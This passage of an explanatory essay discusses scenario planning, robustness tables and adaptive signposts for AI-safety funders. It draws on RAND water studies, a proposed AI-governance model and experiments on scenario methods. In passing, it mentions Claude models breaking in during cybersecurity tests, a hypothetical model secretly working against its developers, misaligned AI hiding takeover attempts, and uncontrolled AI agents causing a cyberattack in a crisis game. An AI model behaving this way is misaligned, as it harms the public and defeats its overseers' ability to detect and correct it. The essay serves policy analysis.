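The Metropolitan Water District of Southern California used the full procedure on its 2010 plan, which allocated resources over 25 years. *Developing Key Indicators for Adaptive Water Planning* describes how analysts ran an enhanced version of the district's main planning model over many thousands of cases, which combined different assumptions about future demand, the climate, conditions in the bay and delta, the yield of local sources, and how hard the plan would be to carry out. The analysts then used cluster analysis to identify the kinds of future in which the core strategy would and would not meet its goals, and used these to choose early-warning indicators.

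The district found this useful enough to fund another study. According to RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study*, that study was completed in early 2020 and tested the district's 2015 plan with the same method. A smaller agency can manage with far fewer runs. RAND's *Addressing Climate Change in Local Water Agency Plans* tested the long-term plan of the El Dorado Irrigation District, in the Sierra Nevada, across just over 50 futures.

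Water agencies already have models of how rain, reservoirs and demand affect one another, and can check them against decades of records. AI funders have no comparable models, so the robustness table relies only on people's estimates. Running the table thousands of times shows which estimates matter, but not whether any of them is right.

### A proposal to model AI governance

Somebody could try to build the missing model, as *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* (Drescher, June 2026) proposes. It would generate tens of thousands of possible futures, and AI policy organisations would use it to find out when their plans fail. Drescher suggests either releasing it as free software that they can adapt or setting up a consultancy to adapt it for them, with a new think tank as a fallback.

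Drescher's main argument is that the field is too complex for a few written scenarios to cover. In the proposal's example, China might blockade Taiwan's chip exports, block the supplies its chip factories need, or invade. The factories might then be destroyed by their owners, defended, captured intact, or left idle because staff stay at home. That makes 12 combinations, without counting differences in how the American or Dutch governments have prepared. For each case, a policy organisation would want to know in advance which officials to approach and with which proposal.

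The proposal draws on two books about deep uncertainty, including the 2003 RAND study by Lempert, Popper and Bankes. It also follows several years of work on AI scenarios, such as the strategy game Intelligence Rising and the research of the group Modeling Cooperation. Drescher welcomes that work but considers most of it illustrative, and knew of no one applying this kind of computer modelling to AI governance. Others had recommended the same methods since at least 2022, including simulations in which governments, companies and users each follow their own rules, but they had not produced a complete application.

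As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a model that searches thousands of political and technical futures for the ones in which a policy fails. The two closest projects do something different. *Toward Coordinated AI Governance* presents AMTAIR, an approach that turns arguments about AI risk into formal models, partly to find interventions that work under several expert worldviews. The AI Futures Project's model, which researchers used for the estimates of delay discussed earlier, is about how fast AI progresses.

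Drescher acknowledges two weak points in the proposal. Policy organisations may not have time to use the model, which Drescher calls a major risk to resolve before launch. If several of them base their plans on the same model, they may also all overlook the same danger. Drescher thinks the benefits outweigh this risk, but also says the field might cope without the model because different organisations happen to be ready for different shocks. A shared model could remove some of that variety. A funder who supports the project should therefore also pay for at least one group that works without the model.

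### Plans that change with the evidence

Another way to deal with a known weakness is to decide in advance what would make you change course. An adaptive plan combines a first action, a list of signposts (observable events or measurements that indicate which kind of future is arriving), and a prepared response to each signpost.

Across the grid of 12 futures, funding alignment research falls behind the best measure by as much as 2.5 percentage points. If the funder plans to fund alignment research but switches to reasoning tools on learning that takeover has a probability of only 3%, the largest shortfall drops to 0.9 points and the number of failures falls from five to two. This assumes that the funder finds out before spending the money.

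#### Choosing signposts

Break-even points help to choose signposts, because an event that can't move any input past its break-even point won't change the decision. Take an invented signpost, that evaluators find a model secretly working against its developers by a given date. Suppose this would happen in 80% of the futures that lead to takeover and 20% of the others. Starting from 8%, the probability of takeover becomes:

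if it appears: (0.08 × 0.8) ÷ (0.08 × 0.8 + 0.92 × 0.2) = 26%

if it does not: (0.08 × 0.2) ÷ (0.08 × 0.2 + 0.92 × 0.8) = 2%

With the other estimates unchanged, a probability of 2% would put reasoning tools first, so this signpost is worth watching. A vaguer signpost, such as a worrying news story about AI, might appear in 60% of the futures that lead to takeover and 50% of the rest. The probability would then be 9.4% if the story appeared and 6.5% if it didn't. Both are above the break-even point of 6.3%, so alignment research would stay ahead of audits in either case.

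#### Three events from 2026

Real events are harder to read, because one event can change several numbers. Three from 2026 that came up earlier are good examples.

The break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests are some evidence for a higher probability of takeover. But they also support the case for outside scrutiny, since Anthropic found one of them while preparing material for METR. If a funder raises the probability of takeover to 9%, alignment research ranks above audits, at 4.29% to 3.52%. If the funder also raises the efficacy of audits against takeover from 0.4 to 0.6, audits rank above alignment research, at 4.38% to 4.29%.

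METR's new access to Anthropic's internal tools could also raise the efficacy of audits. With the original weights, their efficacy against takeover would have to reach 0.525 for audits to catch up. But the access could also reduce what an audit law would add, because Anthropic granted it without such a law.

The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters against biological weapons is a reason to reconsider the probability of misuse, and perhaps to give less credit to safeguards that nobody outside the company can check. The gap alone is unlikely to justify raising that probability from 8% to above the break-even point of 13%.

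#### Signposts that appear too late

The main problem with adaptive plans is that funders may learn of a signpost event too late, as the filter gap also shows. A funder who had chosen "a leading company's filters fail" as a signpost would have learned of the failure only when Anthropic disclosed it, 15 months after it began and four months after it ended.

Drescher expects this to be common where everyone has a reason to hide information. A signpost may then become visible only when it is already time to act. Planners can look for earlier signs, but those tend to cause more false alarms.

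People plotting lock-in and misaligned models attempting takeover would both try to hide what they were doing, so clear signs of either may come last. Erosion would produce plenty of public data, such as labour's share of income, but no obvious moment to respond.

A signpost can also be visible but ambiguous. For *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) at RAND ran a two-hour crisis exercise four times, with participants playing senior American security officials. They faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin, and learned about a week later in the game that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. They preferred different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. The participants wanted a detailed response plan before any such crisis, along with backup systems for critical infrastructure and a way to analyse AI models quickly.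 They formed these views in a game, but officials probably could not build backup power and communications in the week after a real attack.

A warning has to come early enough to complete the response. If training inspectors takes 18 months and the signpost appears only six months before they are needed, training that starts at the signpost will finish a year late. In that case, the funder should pay for the training now and leave only the quick steps until the signpost appears. If even the quick steps would take too long, the funder has to rely on measures already in place, which is a good reason to fund resilience.

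### Do scenario methods improve decisions?

Experiments suggest that scenarios change what people choose. Whether the new choices are better is much harder to establish.

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery under great uncertainty. One group used a decision tool that presented scenarios, and the other a version that presented forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often, largely because its members paid more attention to the worst futures.

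This is the most direct evidence that the format matters, but it supports using scenarios only if people should want robust strategies. Thinking about the worst case helps when people would otherwise ignore it, but it can also lead them to give an unlikely disaster too much weight, as the worst-case rule does.

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) covered three workshops with planners and executives on American freight transport. In one workshop, 27 experts chose how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure before and after working with several scenarios. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, and the share for a more flexible one rose from 12% to 23%. The study had no control group, so a day of discussion without any scenarios might have had a similar effect.

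At a workshop held at a port, experts changed most of their individual judgements after studying scenarios, but their average confidence was 81% both before and after. In earlier experiments with students, confidence fell in one and rose in another. The experts who were certain at the start changed only 37% of their judgements after studying one scenario, compared with 71% for the whole group.

In the port workshop, each expert first studied a single scenario, and the judgements that changed tended to move towards whatever suited it. When an investment was useful in the expert's scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favour, and when it was wasteful there, 69% were against it. Having different people fill in different columns of a robustness table protects against halo effects, but each of them may likewise come to favour the measures that suit their own column. They should all see the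 complete table before anyone recommends a measure.

Scenarios may be most useful to people who need to abandon a plan. In *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024), players ran a simulated business in which the strategy that worked at first stopped working. Those who had imagined several futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so to switch. This helped less when players had been very successful with the old strategy, so scenarios may also do less to change the minds of funders who have a favourite programme.

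Organisations can also use scenarios without changing their decisions. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of 24 large Australian companies, many of which treated climate scenarios as a box to tick in their public reports. Only some showed concrete changes in investment, business models or risk management.

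They also describe a team at NASA's Johnson Space Center that wrote three scenarios taking commercial spaceflight seriously. Many of the center's leaders thought this unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006, they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which assumed the center would remain dominant. The rejected ideas still spread and later contributed to partnerships with industry. Private companies have since carried NASA's astronauts into orbit.

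None of this research compares the long-run results of decisions made with and without scenarios. Phadnis and colleagues doubt that anyone could do so cleanly, since many other things affect how a decision turns out. They mention a field study that linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits, but point out that successful firms may be more likely to use it.

### A checklist for someone else's table

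A reader can judge a published robustness table fairly quickly by asking:

1. Does any catastrophe appear in two columns, and does any serious one appear in none?
2. Do all the measures have the same budget, and do all the probabilities cover the same period?
3. Did the analyst estimate probability and badness separately, and whose values does the badness reflect?
4. Can you trace the most important effects back to adoption, coverage and efficacy?
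5. Do the estimates have ranges, and did the analyst treat blank cells as unknown or as zero?
6. Does the summary mention every measure that does harm in some scenario?
7. What is the smallest change that would put a different measure first, and is it within the range of reasonable estimates?
8. Would the analyst, or whoever paid for the table, benefit if the winning measure got the money?
9. When did somebody last update the table, and what event would make them change it?
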